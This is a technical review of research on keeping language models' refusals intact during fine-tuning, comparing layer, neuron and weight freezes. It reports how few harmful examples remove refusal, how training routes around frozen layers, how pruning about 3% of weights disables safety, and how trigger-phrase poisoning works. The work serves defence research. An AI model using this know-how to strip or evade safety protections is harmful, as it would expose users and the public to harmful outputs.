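Gemma is the only model where freezing the published band might have helped. With that band frozen, it refused more often on every seed than it did without a freeze, and its unsafe rate fell from 85–95% to 66–80%. But the control preserved more refusal than the band did on one of the three seeds, so the advantage could easily be chance. More seeds might confirm a small effect, though most providers would still find a model that refuses fewer than one in five harmful requests unacceptable.

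By Llama Guard's ratings, freezing the published band also made little difference in the other three models. With it frozen, Llama-3 gave 90–99% unsafe answers, Llama-2 gave 81–90% and Phi-3 gave 78–97%, all close to the rates without a freeze.

Whether the original numbering starts at 0 or 1 is also unlikely to matter much. Freezing layers 0–17 of Llama-3.1-8B covers the published Llama-3 band under either numbering, and full fine-tuning with those layers frozen still removed nearly all refusals. Llama-3.1 differs slightly from Llama-3, but if freezing 18 layers didn't protect it, moving a seven-layer band by one layer is unlikely to protect Llama-3.

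### Smaller doses

The larger freeze does much better with fewer harmful examples. The researchers tested each model with 5, 10 or 25 harmful examples, looking for a number at which ordinary fine-tuning removes refusal but the freeze might still preserve it.

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, with freeze | Refusal, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
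| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze preserved almost all refusals and did far better than the control, which is good evidence that the choice of layers matters at these doses. Tulu kept between a fifth and half of its refusals, while its control kept almost none. Qwen kept somewhat more than Tulu, but its control did nearly as well on some seeds, so the Qwen results are weaker evidence that the choice of layers matters.

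The Yi results can't show whether the choice of layers matters, because the matched control also preserved most refusals. A provider could still freeze 40 of Yi's layers at either end and get good protection against ten harmful examples, though the model might then learn the customer's task less well.

Fine-tuning OLMo-2-13B on 5 or 10 harmful examples did not remove its refusals even without a freeze, so these runs could not test whether a freeze helps. A test with 25 examples might, since 25 were enough to remove refusals in a separate set of runs where every layer could change.

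Lee and colleagues tested the freeze across the full range of harmful example counts only on Llama-3.1-8B, where its protection held at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25. On OLMo-2-7B, the freeze must fail somewhere between 25 and 100 examples.

The apparent differences in robustness between models come partly from how easily each one loses its refusals without a freeze. Without a freeze, five examples removed almost all of Llama's refusals, but OLMo-2-7B and Tulu withstood both 5 and 10 in the separate runs. A provider can't assume that an amount of harmful data that is safe for one model is safe for another, even when the two share a base model. Llama and Tulu both come from Llama 3.1, but at 25 examples the freeze had failed on Llama and still preserved some of Tulu's refusals.

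### Harmful examples in an ordinary file

A provider is more likely to receive a file that mixes a few harmful examples with ordinary ones than a file of only harmful examples. Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on files of 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful and the rest came from Alpaca.

| Harmful examples in 100 | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, with freeze | Refusal, matched control | Unsafe, with freeze |
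|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 8–16% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 42–66% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 64–86% |

With 5 harmful examples, the freeze prevented most of the damage by both measures. With 15, it mostly failed, although the unsafe rate was still well below the 82–98% measured without a freeze.

The freeze also preserved roughly 80–90% of the improvement that the model gained from the Alpaca examples when every layer was fine-tuned. The measure was average negative log-likelihood, which shows how improbable the model found correct answers that it had not trained on, so lower is better. The original model scored 1.942. Fine-tuning every layer reduced this to about 1.44–1.53, and fine-tuning with the freeze reduced it to 1.52–1.56.

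The matched control learned the task better than either, with scores of 1.34–1.37. It trained only the first 14 layers, which fits the evidence in the previous section that early layers are especially useful for learning. A provider that freezes the first 18 layers can't train these early layers. This weakens learning modestly here but could weaken it more on a harder task than Alpaca's ordinary instructions.

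None of the fine-tuned models refused any of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the original model refused 6% of them, so the freeze didn't preserve refusal by making the model overcautious.

### Does the count or the fraction matter?

Each of these mixed files contains 100 examples, so the number of harmful examples equals their percentage. But adding the runs that used only harmful data makes it possible to separate the two. The table lists the Llama-3.1-8B results under the freeze in order of dose.

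| Harmful examples | Total examples | Harmful fraction | Refusal with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 91–96% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 74–92% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | still holds |
| 15 | 100 | 15% | 8–14% |
| 25 | 25 | 100% | collapsed |
| 35 | 100 | 35% | 0–4% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 0–1% |

The number of harmful examples predicts these results well. The freeze failed somewhere between 10 and 25 harmful examples, whether or not the file also contained harmless ones. The harmful fraction of the file is a very poor guide, since a file of 5 examples, all harmful, did much less damage than one that was only 15% harmful.

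Adding 95 harmless examples to the 5 harmful ones did not appear to reduce the harm either. The refusal rate was slightly lower than with the harmful examples alone, perhaps because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusal.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the number of harmful examples in a larger study of a different attack, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included the trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data changed. The same pattern held in pretraining, where as few as 250 poisoned documents had similar effects on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the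 largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

This evidence is indirect, because Souly and colleagues didn't freeze any layers. A trigger phrase also lets the model learn to misbehave when the phrase appears without changing how it handles ordinary prompts, so clean data do little to undo the behaviour. Harmful examples without a trigger might interfere more with what the model learns from ordinary ones.

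Tests of other defences often report only the fraction of harmful data. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), raising that fraction from 5% to 30% increased the harmful score of undefended Qwen2.5-7B only from 66.5 to 70.5, because 5% had already caused most of the damage. With Lisa, the defence that alternates between customer data and safety examples, the score rose from 26.3 to 45.0. The paper's own method, which uses eight high-risk requests as fixed "anchors", kept it between 5.4 and 6.5. Tolerance of harmful data differs a lot between defences, and testing at a single fraction would hide this. But varying the fraction without also varying the file size can't show whether the fraction or the number of harmful examples is responsible.

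Lee and colleagues conclude that their freeze protects a customer whose data are accidentally a few per cent harmful. That conclusion is fair for a file of 100 examples. But if protection depends on the number of harmful examples rather than their share of the file, the limit of around 10 would be 1% of a file of 1,000 and 0.1% of a file of 10,000. A customer with 10,000 scraped forum posts could easily exceed it. The provider would then need a filter that removed nearly all of the harmful posts, which is far more than the moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tried could remove.

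### Why the original test came out better

These results are hard to reconcile with the original evaluation of SPPFT. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, but their description of the original data fits only the 2024 version of the SPPFT paper. The 2025 version, which they cite, also includes tests with harmful examples.

Both evaluations froze the published bands in Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3 during full fine-tuning, and both included runs with 100 harmful examples. Li, Yao and colleagues reported that SPPFT did much better than full fine-tuning, but Lee and colleagues found no clear benefit. Differences between models can't explain this disagreement, and neither can the number of harmful examples on its own.

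The scoring method probably can't explain it either. An unusual phrase list could have shifted the original harmful rates considerably, but Lee and colleagues found little or no protection on Llama-2 and Phi-3 by either of their measures. If the original models had merely been giving unhelpful answers without explicitly refusing, the later test should have shown a similar benefit when scored with Llama Guard.

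One remaining difference is that Li, Yao and colleagues mixed 1,000 normal examples with the harmful ones. The Llama-3.1 results suggest that harmless data don't offer much protection, but those files contained at most 95 harmless examples. Ten times as many might reinforce ordinary behaviour enough to offer more protection, especially if the frozen band still distinguishes harmful requests from normal ones.

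Training intensity is another possible cause. For full fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and Adafactor, an optimiser that needs relatively little memory, to fit training on one graphics card. They matched the data and number of passes to their own LoRA experiments, so the original evaluation may well have trained the models more gently. Kim and colleagues showed how much a better choice of settings can reduce the loss of refusal from fine-tuning on harmless data. With a lower learning rate, 100 harmful examples could have an effect closer to that of 10 or 25 in the later experiments, and freezing can still help at those numbers.

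The two groups also took their harmful examples from different mixtures, and some examples remove refusal more effectively than others. This could change how much harmful data the freeze withstands, but it seems less likely to explain why one group found a large benefit and the other found almost none.

Training intensity seems the most likely explanation, though the 1,000 normal examples are nearly as likely. Researchers could separate the two with a fairly small experiment that freezes the published band of layers in Llama-2-7b-chat and trains on the same 100 harmful examples, with and without 1,000 normal ones, at both a high and a low learning rate. Each run would need a matched control and a check that the model had learned the ordinary task, because a learning rate low enough to leave refusal intact might also be too low for the model to learn much.

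## Whether the place where refusal can be recovered is a place to defend

Lee and colleagues chose the layers for their large freeze by removing each model's refusals with fine-tuning, then measuring how much of the original model's processing they had to restore before the refusals returned. They froze every layer up to about that point. This seems a better way to choose layers than scaling weights or comparing angles. The freeze still failed at 100 harmful examples, which casts doubt on the reasoning behind freezing as well as on any particular choice of layers.

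### What the argument for freezing assumes

The case for freezing certain layers starts from the premises that refusal depends on those layers and that fine-tuning removes refusal by changing them. To conclude that freezing them will preserve refusal, we must also assume that the model can't lose its refusals while those layers stay fixed.

Researchers can test the first two premises on an aligned model and a damaged copy of it. The last premise covers every model that training could produce with those layers fixed, so evidence from one damaged model can't establish it.

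The argument is easy to accept because "where refusal is" can mean four different things:

- the layers that *compute* refusal in the aligned model
- the layers where a particular fine-tuning run does the *damage*
- the layers at which researchers can *repair* the damage by putting back original weights or internal states
- the layers whose *protection* is enough to preserve refusal, whatever training does to the rest.

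A provider needs to know which layers give enough protection, but most experiments measure one of the other three.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can look important because it collects signals from earlier layers, even though training wrote the ability into those layers' weights. They copied the weights of individual attention heads and neurons from an instruction-trained model into its base model. The weights that best restored the internal signal for following an instruction tended to be in shallow layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered that signal and passed it on.

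### Putting the original model's state back

*Activation patching* means replacing some of a network's internal values with values saved from another run. In the usual version, one model processes two prompts. For example, copying values from its run on "The Louvre is in" into its run on "The Colosseum is in" can move the prediction from Rome towards Paris, which helps to show where the model handles the landmark. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this version in detail.

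Lee and colleagues use one prompt and two models, the original and the damaged copy:

1. Give both models the same harmful request.
2. Save the original model's vectors after layer $l$, at every token of the prompt.
3. Run the damaged model, but overwrite its vectors after layer $l$ with the saved ones. Its own later layers then finish the computation.
4. Give the token that results to both models and make the same replacement for it. Continue until the answer is complete.
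5. Count the refusals over a set of harmful requests, then repeat the test at other layers.

Let $R(l)$ be the refusal rate with the patch at layer $l$, and let $L$ be the last layer. A patch at $L$ hands over the original model's finished state, so $R(L)$ is the most refusal that patching can recover. The *transition depth* is the shallowest measured layer that recovers at least half of it:

$$\ell^*=\min\{\,l : R(l)\ge \tfrac12 R(L)\,\}$$

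The patch replaces the whole state, so the result is equivalent to a hybrid network with the original model's layers up to $l$ and the damaged model's layers after it. Recovery at layer 15 therefore shows that restoring layers 0–15 together is enough to recover refusal, and that the changes in the later layers don't remove refusal by themselves. It doesn't single out layer 15 because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a restored state at one layer already includes the effects of every earlier layer.

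### Transition depths in six models

The table gives the average depth as a fraction of the network, first at the smallest dose that removed refusal in at least one run and then at 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Smallest effective dose | Depth at that dose | Depth at 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
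| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The transition was deeper at 100 examples than at the smallest effective dose in all six models, though the average was the same at 50 examples as at 100. In this sweep, Lee and colleagues patched only eight layers per model, spaced three to five layers apart, so they could have missed small shifts. But in Qwen the transition moved from 0.38 to 0.65 of the model's depth, or about 13 layers. The depth evidently depends on both the model and the attack, so a provider can't measure it once on the aligned model and assume it applies to every customer's file.

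In a separate set of Llama-3.1-8B runs with 100 examples, refusal came back abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Patching at layer 12 restored refusal on 0–5% of requests, at layer 15 on 77–91%, and at layer 18 on 90–93%. Layers 0–12 include the whole band that Li, Yao and colleagues published for the closely related Llama-3-8B, so restoring that band and every layer before it recovered almost no refusals.

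The recovery depends on what the patched-in state contains, not just on the disruption caused by a large intrusion from another model. The researchers tested this by patching in the original model's state for a different prompt. The state for a harmless prompt restored refusal on at most 10% of requests, and on none at layer 27. The state for another harmful prompt restored refusal on about half of the requests at layers 18 and 23, and on 90–95% at layer 27. By layer 27, the original model's state seems to carry a fairly general signal to refuse that no longer depends much on the particular request.

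The transition depth, where refusal can be repaired, is a poor guide to where the aligned model computes refusal or to where fine-tuning changes the weights most. In the four models the researchers checked, the update's largest changes moved deeper between 50 and 100 examples, while the average transition depth did not change. To refuse, the original model needs a direction in the residual stream called its *refusal direction*. The last layer at which the model writes this direction was above the transition in two models and below it in two.

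### When training can't use those layers

Lee and colleagues next froze different numbers of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, attacked each version with 100 harmful examples, and measured the transition depth again.

| Frozen layers | Transition depth over three seeds |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15–18 |
| 0–17 | 27–28 |
| 0–23 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

Part of this pattern is unavoidable because the two models are identical inside the frozen region, where a patch changes nothing. If the attack succeeds, the transition must lie above the boundary.

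With layers 0–5 frozen, the transition stayed at layer 15, so the attack still relied on the same region while that region was available. With layers 0–17 frozen, the transition could have moved to layer 18, but it jumped about ten layers past the boundary. Patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals, even though the layer-24 patch creates a hybrid with the original model's first 25 layers and only the last seven from the damaged model.

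The researchers call this relocation, though nothing moves within a single model. Each row of the table is a separate training run that removed refusal by changing whichever layers were not frozen. In the last run, which changed fewer layers, the total update was 0.55 times its size without a freeze, but the average change per trainable matrix was 1.57 times as large.

For the other five models, they tested one boundary each.

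| Model | Last frozen layer | Transition without a freeze | Transition with the freeze | Distance above the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 15 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16 | 15–18 | 18 | 2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20 | 19 | 22–23 | 2–3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 39 | 36–40 | 43 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31 | 31 | 35–40 | 4–9 |

These are much weaker examples of relocation. In OLMo-2-7B, the transition with the freeze is within about a layer of where it occurs in some runs without the freeze. Only Llama shows a large jump, and it's unclear why.

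### Patching in the opposite direction

Putting the original state into the damaged model shows which states are sufficient to restore refusal, and putting the damaged state into the original model shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can do a job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but damaging only one has no effect.

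Lee and colleagues took the Llama model attacked with layers 0–17 frozen and patched its state into the original model, which refused 93–95% of the test requests without patching. Patching at layer 12, which was frozen, made no difference, but patching at layers 28, 30 and 31 reduced refusal to zero. When they instead patched in the state of a model trained on harmless data with the same LoRA rank and schedule, refusal stayed at 70–85% at those three layers.

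The result at layer 31 is expected because a patch at the last layer reproduces the damaged model's answer. The result at layer 28 is more informative because the original model's three remaining layers can't restore refusal. Together with the failed repair at layer 24, this suggests that changes around layers 25–28 are especially important in this model.

The reverse patch had a more gradual effect in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B. In Tulu, refusal fell to 88–90% with a patch at layer 16, 28–47% at layer 17 and 12–25% at layer 18. In OLMo-2-7B, refusal was still 97–100% at layer 17, then fell to 53–65% at layer 18 and 10–35% at layer 19. Patching in either direction points to the same few layers just above the frozen boundary.

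All the attacks used ordinary training to reproduce target answers, with at most 100 harmful examples from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Other data or another training objective might remove refusal at different depths, and only Llama has a full series of boundaries. These limits matter for any general account of where the damage goes, but much less for the premise that refusal can't be lost while the located layers stay fixed, which one successful attack is enough to refute.

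### Why a successful repair doesn't predict protection

Patching and freezing both combine original early layers with changed later ones, yet on Llama-3.1-8B they gave opposite results.

| Original layers | Remaining layers | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 92–96% |
| None | All changed by an attack without a freeze | 0% |
| 0–15 | 16–31, taken from an attack without a freeze | 77–91% |
| 0–17 | 18–31, trained while layers 0–17 were frozen | 0–1% |

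The model in the last row has more original layers than the hybrid above it but almost never refuses. The difference must come from what the later layers learned. Write $P_0$ for the original early layers, $S_1$ for the later layers after an attack without a freeze, and $R(P,S)$ for the refusal rate of the combination. Patching shows that $R(P_0,S_1)$ is high. A freeze needs something stronger:

$$R(P_0,S)\ \text{is high for every}\ S\ \text{that training can reach}$$

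Training without a freeze can reduce the loss by changing early and late layers together. Once the early layers stop supplying the signal that later layers need to refuse, training puts little pressure on the later layers to override that signal. If the early layers are frozen, the loss falls only when the later layers learn to comply despite an intact signal. This is the most likely explanation for the table, and it's why the last premise fails even though the evidence for the other two looks good.

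Other research shows that training can divide the same work between layers in different ways. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, combined the early layers of a base model or its fine-tuned descendant with the late layers of either. The test compares how much the fine-tuned late layers raise the score of the descendant's preferred token over the base model's:

$$C=\Delta_D-\Delta_B$$

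Here $\Delta_D$ is the increase when the early layers come from the descendant, and $\Delta_B$ is the increase when they come from the base model. If $C$ is near zero, the late layers don't need their own early layers.

For OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the increase was 3.43 with the base model's early layers and 3.28 with its own. Its late layers had learned a change that works on the output of unmodified early layers. Across five instruction-tuned models, the increase averaged only 0.76 with the base model's early layers and 2.44 with their own.

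Zhou then trained pairs of models to give identical answers, using either ordinary instructions or invented code words to request the format. The code words raised $C$ by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. None of these experiments was about losing refusal, but they support the same general point that a late change that depends on altered early layers in one run may not need them in another.

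Guo and colleagues found signs of a similar override after harmless fine-tuning without freezing any layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the layer-by-layer scores of refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance tokens rose earlier and ended higher. They also measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in a layer's weights. In part of the last layer's feed-forward block, this sensitivity increased 11.2-fold, while the equivalent measure for science questions increased only 1.2-fold. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that standard fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B causes the largest disruption in the mid-to-late layers.

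If harmless fine-tuning does most of its damage in the late layers, the premise that this damage comes from changes to a middle band of layers may also be wrong. Late damage is hard to reconcile with SPPFT's good original results on ordinary data, unless freezing the middle layers preserves a signal strong enough to survive changes in later layers. High sensitivity in the last layer is also only indirect evidence of where the damage occurs.

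Guo and colleagues conclude from their own patching that the final layer is the main cause. They replaced the state only at the position that predicts the first token of the answer, and they measured token scores instead of refusals in complete answers. The state after the last layer determines those scores almost directly, so a patch there should have a large effect even if the damage began in an earlier layer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and patching method can change the conclusion. Differences in these choices may explain much of the apparent conflict with the transition depths above.

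How strongly a model is fine-tuned may also matter. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the stored attention data for earlier tokens between original and fine-tuned models. Some of the fine-tuned models had learned to refuse harmless requests. The original models generally began refusing them too when given the fine-tuned models' stored data for the prompt, and the fine-tuned models mostly stopped when given the original models' data. Learned behaviours of this kind depended less on the stored data after training with a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning, because the changed weights could increasingly produce them as the model wrote its answer. Stronger training may therefore create several routes to the same behaviour, which would make it harder to protect a model by blocking one of them.

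A map of a model's components made before fine-tuning can also go out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the components that Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B used for tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification. These components shifted during fine-tuning, even for a task the model already did well, and the attention components shifted more than the feed-forward ones. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer at which researchers find the refusal direction.

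### The same problem in editing facts

Researchers who tried to edit factual knowledge found a similar gap between locating something in a model and changing it. *Causal tracing* adds noise to the words that name a subject, so that the model no longer recalls a fact about it. It then puts back clean internal states to see which ones restore the answer. If these states show where the model stores the fact, they should also show where to edit it.

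Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, and compared the edit's success at each layer with the tracing result for that layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

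ROME's average success rate was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation even when the researchers tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override information from many others.

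Protection is harder than editing because an editor needs only one layer that works, while a provider that freezes some layers needs refusal to survive changes to all the others. The GPT-J results should have made people cautious about freezing the layers where a method locates refusal, although GPT-J is an old, small model and refusals may behave differently from facts.

Location can still matter when researchers know it for certain. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store invented people's personal details in chosen weights, then tried to erase those details. A simple method restricted to the chosen weights erased the details well, and email addresses erased this way were harder to recover later than those erased by existing methods. The best existing method made the models withhold the details nearly as well, although its changes barely distinguished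 the correct weights from the others (a score of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance).

This is a good argument for precise localisation when the aim is lasting removal. It is a weaker argument for freezing, because an attacker who wants compliance only has to change the model's behaviour. The near-chance score shows that training can suppress a behaviour without targeting the weights that store it. Ordinary alignment also doesn't confine refusal to chosen weights, so a provider doesn't start out knowing which weights store it.

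### A freeze for honest users

A freeze can be useful even if it can be broken, because an honest customer isn't trying to get around it. The low-dose tests on Llama-3.1-8B also showed that freezing the right layers can withstand a handful of harmful examples.

These results support the weaker premise that removing refusal takes more harmful data if the located layers can't change. That fits the explanation above. The later layers can learn to override an intact signal, but this seems to take more training than disrupting the signal at its source. For a provider worried about accidents, raising the number of harmful examples needed to remove refusal from fewer than five to somewhere between 10 and 25 could be worthwhile.

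It is unclear whether the transition depth is the best boundary for this purpose. At low doses, Lee and colleagues compared only one set of early layers with one set of final layers in each model. Freezing fewer early layers might protect almost as well and leave more of them free to learn the customer's task.

### Five checks for a defence based on location

Lee and colleagues propose five checks, drawn from their tests of freezing and of several repairs applied after training:

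1. *Tell the attacker how the defence works.* Refusal fell to zero in attacks on the freeze and on a repair that removes the largest parts of the update.
2. *Report the range of doses.* The Llama freeze works at 5 harmful examples and fails by 100, so either result alone would be misleading.
3. *Test harmless requests.* Without this test, the repair with 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal would have looked almost complete.
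4. *Use a matched control.* Against attacks designed to evade repair, one method based on alignment directions did no better than shrinking the update by the same amount.
5. *Give the defender something to observe.* A detector meant to warn of failed repairs caught only 3 of 14.

The last check is awkward for a provider that relies on freezing, because freezing protects only up to a certain number of harmful examples and the provider doesn't know how many a file contains. A provider that controls the training run can test refusal directly by putting a hundred harmful requests to the finished model before releasing it. This wouldn't stop fine-tuning from removing refusal, but it would catch the near-total failures seen at 100 examples. It could still miss a model trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

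## Protecting neurons and single parameters instead of whole layers

One layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama holds about 218 million weights, and most of them probably support ordinary tasks as well as refusal. Freezing the layer keeps all of them from changing but leaves any critical weights in other layers unprotected. Several groups have therefore tried to protect much smaller parts of a model: single weights, neurons (whole rows or columns of a weight matrix) or particular directions within a matrix.

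### Separating safety from general ability

A weight can matter for refusal just because it matters for language. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to find weights that serve safety alone. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat with two sets of examples, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each set, they scored every weight by

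$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on the answer in example $x$. The score, called SNIP, estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The paper calls each of these entries a neuron, although a neuron normally includes thousands of weights.

The researchers then took the top $q$% of weights in each row by safety score and removed any that were also in the top $p$% by utility score:

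$$S(p,q)=S^{\text{safety}}(q)-S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

Suppose a row has four weights with safety scores of 9, 7, 2 and 1 and utility scores of 8, 1, 9 and 2. The first two weights are in the top half for safety, but the first is also in the top half for utility, so only the second remains.

Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero in this way made Llama-2-7B-chat comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before the change. Removing the top safety weights without the subtraction also made the model stop refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35.

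Wei and colleagues did something similar with directions. For each matrix $W$, they found the output directions that matter most for refusals and those that matter most for ordinary answers. If $\Pi^s$ and $\Pi^u$ project onto these two groups of directions, the part to remove is

$$\Delta W=(I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s W$$

The factor $\Pi^s$ keeps what the matrix writes in the safety directions, and $(I-\Pi^u)$ removes the part that overlaps with the utility directions. In one setting, after the result was subtracted from the matrix, the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse rose to 71% under normal use and 97% with an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimised to defeat refusal). Average accuracy stayed at 0.58.

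This is better evidence of dependence than the scaling test used to identify the published layer bands, because the researchers removed the weights and confirmed that the model kept most of its general ability. However, the result describes only the aligned model in its current state.

### Freezing the selected weights

Wei and colleagues next froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests to which the fine-tuned model responded without a refusal phrase.

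| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights helped noticeably with 10 fine-tuning examples but barely with 100. That is far more than the 3% of weights whose removal destroys refusal, so the freeze probably covered most of the weights that refusal needed. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. The layer experiments two years later fit that explanation well.

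The comparison has no random freeze of the same size, so the benefit at 10 examples may not come from the choice of weights.

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues compared this approach with SPPFT. Freezing safety-critical neurons protected refusal less than freezing the band of layers, even though both methods froze the same share of weights. The difference must therefore come from which weights they froze. One likely reason is that Wei and colleagues' rule picks weights from every row of a matrix, which leaves every layer partly trainable.

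### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They argue that when a model can already carry out harmful requests, safety alignment teaches it only whether to fulfill or refuse a request, plus a few standard ways to refuse. If the task is that simple, a small number of components should be enough to perform it.

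Li and Kim tested the first part of their hypothesis by giving models a harmful request alone, then the same request followed by the start of a refusal or the start of a compliant answer. The internal state for the request alone was closer to the refusing version in aligned models, and closer to the compliant version in models trained only to follow instructions. Li and Kim accept that this pattern is necessary for their hypothesis but doesn't prove it. In aligned models, the state was closer to the refusing version in every layer, including the earliest, which gives little support to the idea of a distinct middle band.

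To find the important components, they scored each neuron or channel $j$ by how much its activation varies across a set of examples, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights:

$$I_j=\mathrm{Var}(X_j)\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert^2$$

Each unit gets one score on safety examples and another on utility examples. Removing units in order of these scores, and watching which abilities suffered, gave four groups:

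- *Safety critical units* have a much higher safety score than utility score.
- *Utility critical units* have the opposite pattern.
- *Redundant units* have low scores on both.
- *Complex units* are all the rest, and contribute to both.

Only 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct were safety critical. Removing them raised the attack success rate without a system prompt from 18% to 84% in Llama-2 and from 29% to 93% in Llama-3. Average accuracy on general tasks fell by 1.3 points in Llama-2 and 3.6 points in Llama-3. About 71% of the units in Llama-2 and 85% in Llama-3 were complex units, which contribute to both safety and other abilities.

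The scoring rule may miss some important units. A unit that activates equally strongly for every harmful request hardly varies across the safety examples, so it would get a low safety score even if refusal depended on it.

### What the 7.5% freeze achieved

Li and Kim then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly. In one setting they froze the safety critical units and the top 6% of complex units, about 7.5% of the model in total. In another they froze every safety critical and complex unit. The table shows the share of answers to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, that GPT-4 put in the most harmful category.

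| Model and data | Before | Neither group frozen | 7.5% frozen | All safety and complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

The 7.5% freeze prevented 44–56% of the rise in Llama-2 and 18–26% in Llama-3. That is a useful reduction for such a small freeze. In NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, Li describes the freeze as letting a model keep the original's safety characteristics. That description is too generous, especially for Llama-3, because much of the rise remained.

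The partly frozen models trained for twice as many epochs and reached equal or lower training loss, so learning less doesn't explain why they stayed safer. Scores on general benchmarks were similar with and without the freeze.

It is less clear that the choice of units made the difference. Li and Kim compare their results with LoRA and two other methods that train few weights. All three damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did, so training fewer weights doesn't automatically preserve safety. But LoRA still changes every matrix it is attached to, so it is a poor substitute for a control that freezes a random 7.5% of units.

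The Llama-3 runs also happen to test layer freezing, because Li and Kim froze the first 12 of the model's 32 layers to save computation, apparently in every run. Those 12 include at least six of the seven layers in the published safety band. Fine-tuning on Dolly still raised the share of AdvBench requests answered without a refusal phrase from 1.5% to 61.2%. This is hard to reconcile with SPPFT's average rise of 3.5 points on ordinary data, though the training data and settings differ.

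The paper concludes that the neuron is the basic functional unit of safety. The experiments show that removing a few neurons can disable refusal, but they don't compare neurons with single weights or layers at the same total size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, draws a more limited conclusion from such work. It argues that localised components suggest some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

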